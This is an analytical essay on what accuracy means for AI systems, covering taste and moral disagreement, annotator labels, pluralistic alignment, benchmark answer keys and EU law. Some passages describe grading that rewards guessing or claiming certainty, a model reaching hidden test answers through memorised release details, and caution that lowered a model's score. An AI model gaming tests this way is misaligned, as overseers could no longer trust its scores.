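On the simplest account, when Bob says "Aubergines are tasty", he is reporting that he likes them. He and Margaret can then both be right, but they no longer disagree. That makes it hard to explain why "No, they aren't" is a natural reply, when Margaret wouldn't reply "No, I'm not" if Bob said "I'm hungry".

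Bob might instead be making a claim about typical responses, such as that most people like aubergines. This restores the disagreement, and a survey could settle it. But a man who hates liquorice can say "Most people like it, but it isn't tasty" without contradicting himself. The account works better for "offensive", since someone who isn't bothered by a joke can still admit it is offensive because of how it affects the people it mocks.

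Kölbel prefers a form of relativism. On his account, Bob and Margaret disagree about a single claim, which is true relative to Bob's standards of taste and false relative to Margaret's. He rejects step 4 because he thinks a belief is mistaken only if it is untrue relative to the believer's own standards. The American philosopher John MacFarlane holds that whether a claim is true depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. Suppose a woman loved fish fingers as a child and said they were tasty, but now finds them disgusting. By her present standards, what she said was false, so MacFarlane thinks she should take it back, even though she had good reason to say it then. Neither philosopher has to extend relativism to every subject, as Protagoras did.

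*Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* objects that ordinary disagreement sometimes gives people a reason to change their minds, whereas faultless disagreement, as relativists describe it, never does. That seems acceptable for taste in aubergines but harder to accept for whether a comment is offensive, because people do reconsider a joke when they learn how others took it. A relativist can answer that these people have learned something about the joke, or that their standards have changed.

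On the last account, Bob is expressing an attitude, much as he would by saying "Yum", and what he expresses is neither true nor false. He and Margaret still clash, as two people do when one wants aubergines for dinner and the other doesn't. But the account has trouble with sentences in which "tasty" expresses no such attitude, such as "If liquorice is tasty, the children will eat it". Defenders have proposed ways to handle these sentences, but none is as simple as the original idea.

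The accounts also differ in what an answer would have to match to be accurate.

| What "aubergines are tasty" does | What an accurate answer has to match |
|---|---|
| Reports the speaker's liking | Whether the speaker likes them |
| Describes typical responses | How people in some group respond |
| Makes a claim that is true relative to a judge | The standards of the judge in question |
| Expresses an attitude | Nothing, though a report of people's attitudes can be accurate |

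Philosophers have used faultless disagreement as evidence both for and against several of these views, so Bob and Margaret's disagreement is unlikely to settle which view is right. An AI system can give an accurate answer without settling this. On every view, there is a fact about whether Margaret will enjoy the aubergines at a particular restaurant, and a system with a record of her past orders can predict it well or badly. A plain "Yes, they're tasty" from a system that has never eaten anything is a problem because it doesn't specify whose taste it means.

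### Moral claims

Moral realists think that "slavery is wrong" is more like "goldfish remember things for months" than like "aubergines are tasty". In their view, slavery was wrong even in societies where nearly everyone approved of it.

We can apply the test we used for liquorice and imagine that everybody came to approve of slavery. Few people would say that slavery would then be acceptable. This seems to favour realism, but the test is less decisive here because an anti-realist can give the same answer. We judge the imagined society by the moral standards we have now, and by those standards its slavery is wrong. Someone who thinks moral claims express attitudes can therefore condemn slavery in every possible society, whatever the people there think of it.

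Persistent disagreement doesn't settle whether moral questions have correct answers. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that moral realism can allow for faultless disagreement, provided that "faultless" describes how people formed their beliefs. Two people might reason equally well about euthanasia and reach opposite conclusions, and one of them could still be wrong.

If someone asks an AI system whether capital punishment is wrong and it replies that 55% of people support it, it may have accurately answered a different question. Moral realists will say that the percentage doesn't settle the moral question. Many anti-realists would be dissatisfied too, since a person trying to decide usually wants reasons. The system can be accurate about what follows from each position and about the facts each side relies on, such as whether executions deter murder. Realists and anti-realists disagree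 about whether there is also a moral fact for it to get right.

### One correct label

Developers who want a system to recognise offensive comments usually start by paying people, known as raters or annotators, to label examples. When raters disagree, the developers often keep the majority's label and discard the others as errors.

Aroyo and Welty (2015) attacked this practice in *Truth Is a Lie*. They asked raters which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. Everyone agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first treatment for typhus expressed "treats". But raters split over a sentence that said people had used the insecticide DDT against the carriers of typhus when antibiotics were scarce. The second sentence suggests that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't state it directly. The disagreement showed that this sentence was vague, which a majority label would have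 hidden.

Aroyo and Welty also conclude, more broadly, that outside mathematics truth is entirely relative and most closely related to agreement. Their own evidence counts against this. One sentence said only that a physician was the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a disease of the joints, but medical experts marked it as saying that one causes the other, because they knew this was so. Aroyo and Welty treat this as a mistake about what the sentence expresses, which would hardly make sense unless there were a fact about that. They also screen out raters who constantly disagree with the crowd and with every other individual rater, because they consider these people to be doing the job badly.

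So raters can disagree because a sentence is vague, somebody was careless, some of them know more than others, or they have different standards. Only the last kind of disagreement resembles Bob and Margaret's.

### Six raters out of ten

Suppose ten people judge whether a comment is offensive. Five belong to the group that the comment mocks, and all five say yes. The other five don't belong to it, and one of them says yes. Developers could summarise these answers in three ways:

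- by the majority label, which is "offensive"
- by the overall distribution, which is 60% yes and 40% no
- by the distribution within each group, which is 100% yes in the mocked group and 20% yes in the other.

The majority label is the same as it would be if all ten had said yes. The logarithmic penalty makes the cost of this visible. Suppose that a system states a probability that a rater will say "offensive", and we average its penalty over the ten raters. If it states 0.6, the average is:

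−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67

If it has learned to treat the majority label as certain and states 0.99, the average is:

−(0.6 × ln 0.99 + 0.4 × ln 0.01) ≈ 1.85

If it gives 0.99 for the mocked group and 0.2 for the other, the average falls to about 0.26. The overall figure of 60% is correct, but it describes neither group well.

"Six of these ten raters said yes" is an objective fact. It would remain true if all ten later changed their minds, and anyone who reports that seven said yes is wrong. But it describes only these raters. If the developers had recruited two people from the mocked group and eight from the other, and each group's members had said yes at the same rate as before, about 36% would have been expected to say yes, and the majority label would probably have been "not offensive". The right mix depends on what the developers want to know. To learn how the country's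 adults would react, they should recruit a cross-section of adults. To learn whether the comment hurts the people it mocks, they should give those people's answers the most weight. Five raters per group is also far too few to justify 99% confidence about anyone else.

### Systems that learn from disagreement

Researchers now often train systems on the whole spread of raters' judgements, with mixed results so far. With "soft labels", the system learns to predict the share of raters who said yes, while in "perspectivist" training it learns to predict each rater's judgement separately.

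*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared three ways of training a language model on social media posts. Three raters had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label.

| Training method | Accuracy when raters agreed | Accuracy when raters disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% |
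| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% |
| A separate output for each rater | 82.6% | 54.5% |

The researchers take the fall of 22 to 28 percentage points to show that no training method can repair unreliable labels. But a human would also do badly on this test, because when two of three raters choose a label, a rater picked at random from the three agrees with the majority only two-thirds of the time. The low scores on disputed posts therefore partly reflect the lack of an agreed answer.

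Muhumuza and colleagues also have evidence that many raters weren't simply careless. Raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 58% had highlighted largely the same words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. These raters apparently saw the same thing in the post but had different thresholds for calling it hateful. With only three raters per post, though, the researchers can't rule out that a rater misread it.

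Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether its comments were sexist, and they disagreed on 34%. All nine raters did well on hidden test items with clear answers, so they were paying attention. Yet one Moroccan rater called about a third of the comments sexist, and another more than half.

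Soft labels brought the predictions of smaller Arabic models closer to the raters' judgments on most disputed comments, but generally made the models less accurate on unanimous ones. None of the models reliably predicted which comments people would dispute. Given one disputed comment and one unanimous one, the best model would pick the disputed one 67% of the time, compared with 59% for a method that only counted words.

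OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra matched the majority labels slightly better than the smaller models did, but it made different mistakes. Even when it had the raters' definition of sexism, it often called religious advice about modesty sexist. In 23 of 35 such cases, all three raters had said the comment wasn't sexist. One of these comments told a "sister" that Muslim women have a duty to wear the hijab. The model was wrong relative to these raters, but raters in another country might have agreed with it, and a realist about sexism could say that these raters were mistaken. The score measures only how well the model predicts these raters' judgements.

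Predicting the judgements of particular people is harder still. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which teams predicted how individual raters would judge whether a reply was ironic. The best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. The winners found that a rater's earlier judgements helped a great deal while age, gender and similar details barely helped, though another team did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. So dividing people into groups, as in the example of the ten raters, can still hide a lot of variation within each group.

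Two other results suggest that current methods do worst where people are most divided. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, found that models often underestimate how far raters are split into opposing camps. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found that language models were worse at predicting disagreement when trained to reason towards answers that a program could check. This training rewards correct answers, so it may teach a model to look for a single correct answer even where people reasonably differ.

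### Scoring a prediction of opinions

Researchers also disagree about how to score these systems. Under log loss, a perfect prediction of a 6–4 split gets a penalty of 0.67, while a perfect prediction of a unanimous judgement gets 0. Leonardelli and colleagues say log loss has counterintuitive properties, and they replaced it with measures of the distance between the predicted and actual shares, so that a perfect prediction always gets 0.

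But distance can reward misreporting when there are only a few raters. Suppose 80% of people would call a comment offensive, and the testers ask three of them at random. All three will say yes 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time. A system that knows the true figure and states 80% will be 20.5 percentage points away from the three raters' share on average. If it states 100%, it will be only 20 points away on average, so it does better by claiming that everyone agrees, just as the forecaster in the earlier case does best by claiming to be certain of rain. Distance therefore measures reasonably well how closely a system matches the raters who took part, but it is a poor measure of how well the system knows the wider population unless the testers ask many people.

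### Paying people to be honest

All these methods assume that raters say what they think. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes raters who expect to lose pay if their answers differ from what the client wants. Such raters may agree only because they have guessed the client's opinion.

When people report facts, an employer can check some of the answers. Nobody can check whether a rater really found a joke offensive. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, proposed a method for this situation, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives her own answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. She earns points for good predictions, and her own answer earns:

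ln(share of people who gave the answer / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n predictions. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

This rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone starts out believing that either 70% or 30% of people find jokes like this offensive, and that the two are equally likely. Ruth finds the joke offensive. Her reaction is more likely if the true figure is 70%, so she now gives that figure a probability of 0.7. She predicts that 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58% will say "offensive". By the same reasoning, people who don't find it offensive predict 42%.

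| What the population is really like | Points for "offensive" | Points for "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| 70% find it offensive | 0.28 | −0.43 |
| 30% find it offensive | −0.43 | 0.28 |

If Ruth answers honestly, she expects 0.7 × 0.28 − 0.3 × 0.43 ≈ 0.07 points. If she lies, she expects −0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 0.28 ≈ −0.22 points. She therefore does better by telling the truth, even though nobody can check what she actually thinks.

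Prelec's proof requires a large number of people who share the same starting beliefs and expect one another to be honest. Two groups with very different ideas about what the public thinks would not meet the requirement for shared beliefs. Even when the method works, it only gives people a reason to report their opinions sincerely. It can't make those opinions true or determine whose opinions developers should collect.

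In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues used a related idea to find correct answers to factual questions. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know that it isn't also know that the mistake is common, so they predict that most people will say yes. The correct answer, "no", is therefore more popular than predicted. The method relies on some people knowing the answer and knowing that others don't. There is nothing comparable for a minority to know about Bob and Margaret's aubergines.

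### Is Kosovo an independent state?

Disputes over status, such as whether Kosovo is a state, differ from both matters of taste and ordinary questions of fact. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008. The United States and most members of the European Union recognise it as a state, Serbia doesn't, and it isn't a member of the United Nations. In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised that the declaration had not broken international law, but didn't rule on whether Kosovo was a state. Kosovo has its own government, parliament and courts. People who disagree about whether it is a state can accept all of these facts.

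How to classify Kosovo is disputed, and the answer depends partly on what makes something a state. On one theory in international law, a territory is a state if it has a permanent population, defined borders, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. On another, it becomes a state when other states recognise it. The second theory makes statehood depend on opinion, or at least on official decisions, and it has no threshold for how many recognitions are enough. The astronomers who reclassified Pluto had an organisation that could vote on a definition, but nobody has comparable authority over the word "state", and much more depends on whether a territory counts as one.

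People disagree about whether Kosovo had a right to secede as well as about what the word "state" means. An accurate answer can still keep these questions separate. "Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and many countries recognise it, but Serbia doesn't" contains several claims that anyone can check. "Kosovo is a state if effective government is enough" makes the answer conditional on a criterion for statehood and implies that Kosovo meets it. An unqualified yes or no to whether Kosovo is a state relies on a criterion without stating it.

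In 2025 a team led by Hyrije Mehmeti tested ChatGPT, China's DeepSeek and Russia's Alice with 100 prompts about Kosovo, the western Balkans and other disputed subjects. Mehmeti (2026) reports in *When chatbots become 'answer engines'* that most answers were broadly accurate, especially those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek, although both made errors. Alice refused or evaded the most questions. The team also asked three sensitive questions in English from six countries in the region. ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave fairly consistent answers, while Alice answered in Russian in some countries and refused to answer in others.

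The team also measured how similar the answers were. ChatGPT and DeepSeek often described Kosovo in very similar terms, but they could have learned the same wording from the same sources. Differences between answers aren't necessarily errors, and Mehmeti is right that accuracy alone doesn't make an answer neutral. One chatbot might begin with the declaration of independence, and another with the 1999 UN resolution that affirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity. Both would be stating facts, but readers might come away with opposite impressions.

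Governments sometimes dispute settled facts. Russia's government, for example, claims that the 2022 massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha was staged. A study by Policy Genome put seven questions about such claims to Western, Russian and Chinese chatbots, and found that the language of the question affected how likely the answers were to contain propaganda (Euronews, 2026). Recognition by every government would, on one theory, make Kosovo a state, but no declaration by governments could change the fact that people were killed in Bucha.

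### Answering people who disagree

Researchers who want AI systems to serve people with different values call their aim pluralistic alignment. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three forms it could take, and Mitchell Gordon and colleagues had already proposed another for systems that label content:

- The system sets out the range of reasonable answers.
- It answers from whichever perspective the user asks for.
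- It gives each answer as often as people in some population would.
- It predicts how each rater would judge a comment, and the user chooses a panel whose predicted verdict counts. This is called jury learning.

Setting out the range of reasonable answers works well for Kosovo's status, where people need to know that there is a dispute. But the system's designers have to decide which answers are reasonable. People who believe the Bucha massacre was staged will call the system biased if it leaves that claim out, but including it would present a falsehood as one opinion among several. The designers can base their decision on evidence rather than on how many people would complain.

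Answering from a chosen perspective has a similar problem. A vegetarian who asks for restaurant advice wants the system to adopt her preferences, which does her no harm. But a man who asks for an answer about vaccines from the perspective of someone who distrusts them could get an accurate description of what such people believe and mistake it for an accurate description of vaccines. The system can prevent this by telling him which description it is giving.

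A model whose answers match the spread of opinion in a population is useful for simulating a survey, but it is a bad way to answer one person's factual question. If 10% of the population believed that the Moon landings were faked, the model would give that answer one time in ten. In *Truth Machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) warn that language models already tend to repeat popular misconceptions, and that a system built to find truth may find only consensus. They also hold that the supposedly objective labels used to train AI are always subjective, because designers decide how to define the problem. But their warning about popular misconceptions assumes that something other than popularity makes those beliefs false.

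Jury learning has the advantage of making the choice of judges explicit, where a majority label hides it, but the choice is no easier. With the ten raters, a panel drawn from the mocked group would call the comment offensive, while one drawn from the others probably would not. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend asking people from the communities that hateful posts target, but they acknowledge that this exposes those people to more abuse and raises the question of who can speak for a community.

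Another reason to prefer those raters is that they sometimes know things that others don't. Munir and colleagues describe a study in which students saw less aggression in tweets from Chicago than members of the local community did. The community members may have been quicker to call a tweet aggressive because they wanted to protect their neighbours, but they may also have recognised threats that the students missed. If a phrase is local slang for a planned attack, a student who thinks it harmless is mistaken, and it would be wrong to report the two readings as equally valid perspectives. So before a system presents a disagreement as a difference of opinion, its developers need to find out whether either side would change its mind if it knew what the other knows.

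## What stands in for reality when AI systems are graded and regulated?

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) includes the question of when the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. A language model's reply of June 24, 1896 counts as correct. Graders can't check the birth itself, so they compare the reply with a date that somebody looked up earlier, which stands in for the fact.

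AI researchers call such reference answers "ground truth". They also use other stand-ins, and each can mislead in its own way.

| What testers compare a reply with | Typical use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A reference answer | Short factual questions | The answer may be wrong or out of date |
| People's ratings | Chat | People may prefer a fluent falsehood |
| A source document | Summaries | The document may be false |
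| A formal proof | Mathematics | The formal statement may not be the one the mathematician meant |
| Program tests | Code | The tests may reject good code or accept bad code |
| A later event | Forecasts | Somebody may record the event wrongly |

Ratings are risky because wrong answers can look right. Munn and colleagues recall that Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, banned answers written by ChatGPT a week after its release. Many were wrong, but they typically looked good and took almost no effort to produce.

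Even a formal proof, which seems much safer, depends on how somebody translated the original claim into the language of a program such as Lean. The program then checks that every step follows from the axioms. In Lean, subtraction on the counting numbers stops at zero, so "2 − 3 = 0" has a valid proof, but that proof would mislead anybody who took it to be about ordinary subtraction.

### True to the document, false about the world

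*Thomson* (2026) lists two very different tests of factuality. In one, a model answers factual questions from memory. In the other, it answers a question about a long document it has been given, for example what a court concluded according to a legal text on medical marijuana. Three language models then judge whether every statement in the reply comes from the document.

A reply can pass the second kind of test and still be false. Suppose a pet shop claims in a leaflet that goldfish have a three-second memory, and a customer asks a chatbot to answer from the leaflet alone. The reply "three seconds" would pass and the reply "months" would fail, even though goldfish can remember things for months. In a similar example from Munn and colleagues, a model trained only on European texts from before 1500 would put the Earth at the centre of the universe, as its sources did.

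Fidelity is accuracy about what the document says, not a second kind of truth. The two replies about goldfish therefore conflict only if we forget which question the customer asked.

In some cases a document settles the facts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) mentions an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a passenger he could claim a discount after flying. The airline's rules determined whether he could, so a reply faithful to the rules would also have been true.

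### How a set of factual questions gets its answers

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, contains 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. It counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by declining to answer every question. Lin and her colleagues therefore also measured how informative the replies were. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and larger models were generally less truthful. According to Haas and colleagues, current models do so well on TruthfulQA that researchers can no longer learn much about them from it.

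OpenAI released a harder set, SimpleQA, in 2024. It has 4,326 short questions, mostly about obscure facts, and each answer has at least two web pages behind it, found by different people. This didn't prevent errors. Haas and colleagues found wrong answers, and also 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, probably because the question writers had found an easy way to produce a lot of them. They cut the set down to 1,000 questions:

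1. They removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled one another.
2. They removed questions whose sources were on websites that restrict AI companies' use of their pages.
3. They balanced the topics and the types of answer.
4. They removed ambiguous questions and those on which sources disagreed, and allowed a range of answers for numbers.
5. They removed the questions that all the leading models they tried could answer.

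Haas and colleagues revised the answer key to accept ranges for numerical answers. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the key now accepts anything between 33.7586 and 33.8022. With such ranges, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5% to 58.4%. The score rose because the researchers had decided how precise an answer needed to be, while the model and the facts stayed the same.

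Researchers usually have another language model decide whether a reply matches the key. One question is how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The answer in the key is 200, and a model replied that she classified three per minute, or 180 per hour. The grading model marked replies like this one inconsistently. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, checked 240 replies by hand with the help of a second rater. A language model's grades agreed with the final labels on 97.1% of them, compared with 83.8% for a simple program that looked for matching words.

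*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) presents a test of 2,104 questions about things many users want to know. People confirmed that each answer is in Wikipedia. Half of the questions are private so that developers can't train on them. The test can't cover facts that Wikipedia lacks, and a mistake in Wikipedia could end up in the answer key.

Scores on these tests are still far from perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result on SimpleQA Verified in September 2025, with 55.6 out of 100. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that the newer Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the questions on the original SimpleQA correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 each answered 49% correctly. The two tests use different scores, so 71% and 55.6 aren't directly comparable.

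### The questions that testers leave out

Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions because they were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. This makes sense for a test of memory, since testers can't fairly mark a reply wrong when they don't know the right answer. But it means a high score is evidence only about settled questions, and doesn't show how well a system would describe the dispute over Kosovo's status.

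Another test, AbstentionBench, does include contested questions. *TIAR* (2026) describes it as covering six situations in which a model ought to decline to answer, including questions with unknown answers, questions with false premises, and subjective questions. Its answer key therefore counts a direct answer to a subjective question as a mistake, which many philosophers would dispute. A relativist about taste, for example, thinks that "yes, they're tasty" can be correct relative to some standard.

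Agreement between sources is the testers' evidence that an answer is right, but it doesn't make the answer right. If it did, SimpleQA could hardly have contained wrong answers that two people had each found a source for. Someone who thinks accuracy is undefined might still object that testers make it look well defined by keeping only the questions on which everyone agrees, and that objection has some merit.

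### Why the usual grading rewards guessing

Even with a perfect answer key, a test can encourage systems to give false answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their explanation has two parts, the first of which concerns pretraining. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so it can only know the ones it has read. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed by counting the items that appear in it exactly once. If many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues use this to show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained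 model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors. The result is for a simplified setting, and it doesn't apply to a model that has since learned to admit ignorance.

The rest of the explanation is that models don't learn to say "I don't know" because most tests don't reward it. These tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models have no information about the birthdays of 3,650 people. One says "I don't know" every time and scores 0. The other guesses a date every time and scores about 10, despite getting about 3,640 wrong.

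Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth gave some credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for a fairly good answer that contained falsehoods. *Composition Collapse* (2026) still counts "insufficient evidence" as a wrong answer to questions about real facts from before the end of the model's training data, though it accepts that answer for invented people and places.

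Ranking models by accuracy puts OpenAI's o4-mini slightly ahead of GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, even though o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

SimpleQA Verified reduces the problem by using an F1 score, which combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share of its attempts that are correct. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, the score is:

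F1 = 2C / (N + A)

A model that gets 50 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 20 scores 100/180, or 55.6%, the same score as Gemini 2.5 Pro. One more guess raises its expected score if the chance of being right is more than C / (N + A), which is half the current score. To maximize its score, this model should therefore guess whenever it is more than about 28% sure. That is better than always guessing, but few people would want a doctor to give answers with so little confidence.

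### Answer only if you are 75% sure

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper has a misprint here and gives 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) A model whose answer has a probability p of being correct expects to earn:

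p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is above zero only if p is more than 0.75.

| Chance that the answer is correct | Expected points for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0 | Either |
| 90% | +0.6 | Answer |

For any threshold t, the expected score is (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The rule therefore requires less than the scoring rules for forecasters do, because a model only has to act on whether its probability is above or below t, without stating the probability.

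Kalai and colleagues tested whether this would change which methods look good. They took a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers conflict. They measured its effect first on ordinary accuracy, then on a score with a stated penalty of 1 point for errors:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | With the double check | Penalised score | With the double check |
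|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The double check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy but raises its penalised score, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would drop a method that prevents errors. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy also rose from 37% to 46% when it was told never to decline, so part of its low accuracy came from caution rather than ignorance.

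The models didn't follow the rule well, though. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero without the double check, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to everything.

Moon found that smaller models respond more to the wording of the instructions than to the threshold. He tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of the questions on average. When he added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the figure by less than one percentage point, when it should have risen. Without the line, some models declined questions at a low threshold and then answered them at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed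 the same. The models barely took account of the threshold even when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be correct. So a model that often says "I don't know" isn't necessarily considering how likely it is to be right.

The remedy also leaves people to choose the threshold t. Kalai and colleagues say that the value of a reply depends on the context and is subjective, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. They also concede that users rarely state a threshold. But a subjective choice of t does not make accuracy subjective, because t sets only the penalty for giving a wrong birthday and does not affect which birthday is wrong.

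### When the answer key is wrong

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in software. It has 500 problems, and a fix counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. Three engineers had checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 problems that the company's o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

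- In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow. One problem asked for a diagram tool to show the types of variables. The tests failed any solution that didn't contain a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One set checked the fixes for three faults, though the problem described only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had various flaws.

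These roughly 82 problems are about 16% of the set, so an excellent programmer who had never seen the tests might have scored no more than about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. Models could exceed the limit by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details of a later software release that revealed what the hidden tests required.

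OpenAI audited only the problems that o3 struggled with, so the remaining 362 are probably less flawed in this way. But the audit was unlikely to find tests that accept bad code, because a model whose bad code passes appears to have solved the problem. Checking an answer key only where a favoured model fails tends to raise that model's score.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI later found that about 30% of that test's 731 public problems had serious flaws too, according to NeuronFeed, a news site. Mathematics tests have also contained errors. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematical problems. The revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

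People who correct an answer key have to assume that the right answer can differ from the one in the key. The engineers who called a test too narrow had to judge the code by something other than the test, such as whether the diagram tool showed the types of variables, as the problem required. People chose that requirement, but their choice didn't determine whether the tool met it.

This doesn't commit anyone to a particular theory of truth. A coherence theorist can say that the faulty answers in FrontierMath didn't fit with the rest of mathematics, and a follower of Peirce can say that they didn't survive further inquiry. But the corrections are a problem for anyone who thinks accuracy can only mean agreement with whatever labels people have chosen, because that view makes it hard to explain why Epoch should have replaced one set of labels with another.

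### Is ground truth constructed?

Munn and colleagues think the phrase "ground truth" hides this work. They repeat a saying that data is never raw, because somebody always has to "cook" it. One of their examples is a group of medical AI systems that unexpectedly failed in real healthcare. The reference answers recorded what experienced doctors knew, but not the practical skill they used to reach their judgments.

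They are right that people construct the key and can easily leave out what matters most. A realist can accept this, just as she can accept that people invented the temperature scale. The medical example even supports her view, since the systems failed because patients and hospitals weren't as the key implied. If the key had been the only truth available, the systems would have been accurate and there would have been no failure to report.

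A system with a high score is accurate about whatever the questions cover, as judged by whoever wrote the answers. Realists sometimes conclude too quickly that such a system is accurate about medicine, and the critique is stronger against that claim.

Li and colleagues similarly argue that accuracy is not truth. They observe that in law and philosophy "accuracy" often means consistency with a predetermined set of reference data. In that sense a system could be accurate and still wrong, as the goldfish leaflet shows. They worry that high scores will make people trust a system's remaining errors more. They also say that truth involves social coherence, which is harder to accept, because a false accusation of murder doesn't become partly true when it fits what the neighbours already believe.

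Munn and colleagues also argued in 2023 that a language model can't compare its claims with reality, because it has no access to anything beyond its data. This is less true of current systems. A web search only gives a model more documents, but running a program gives it the program's actual output, regardless of what anyone has written about the program.

### Accuracy in European law

According to Li and colleagues, a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, and it invented a story that he had killed his children. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint about this in 2025 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The group had complained in 2024 that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure.

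The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate given what they use it for. The regulation doesn't define "accurate", but Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 defines "inaccurate" as incorrect or misleading about any matter of fact, so a harsh opinion of someone isn't inaccurate merely because others disagree.

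Nobody needs a theory of truth to see that the Norwegian story was inaccurate, and the difficult questions are practical. A company can correct a date in a database, but a language model has no single entry for a person that an engineer could edit. Li and colleagues report that Sweden's data protection authority recommends measures such as checking replies against documents, setting confidence thresholds and having people review the output. Two questions remain open: how many errors are tolerable once a company has taken such steps, and whether a warning about the chatbot's mistakes makes any difference, which noyb argues it doesn't.

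Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers accuracy too, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy for their purpose, and the instructions for use must state that level and how the provider measured it. The act leaves the choice of measure and minimum to technical standards, benchmarks and the providers themselves. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, later than the act originally required.

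Article 15 of the AI Act concerns how a system performs over many cases, while the GDPR protects each person from false data about them. A system that was right about 99.9% of people might have an appropriate level of accuracy under the AI Act, but the man it falsely called a murderer could still complain under the GDPR.

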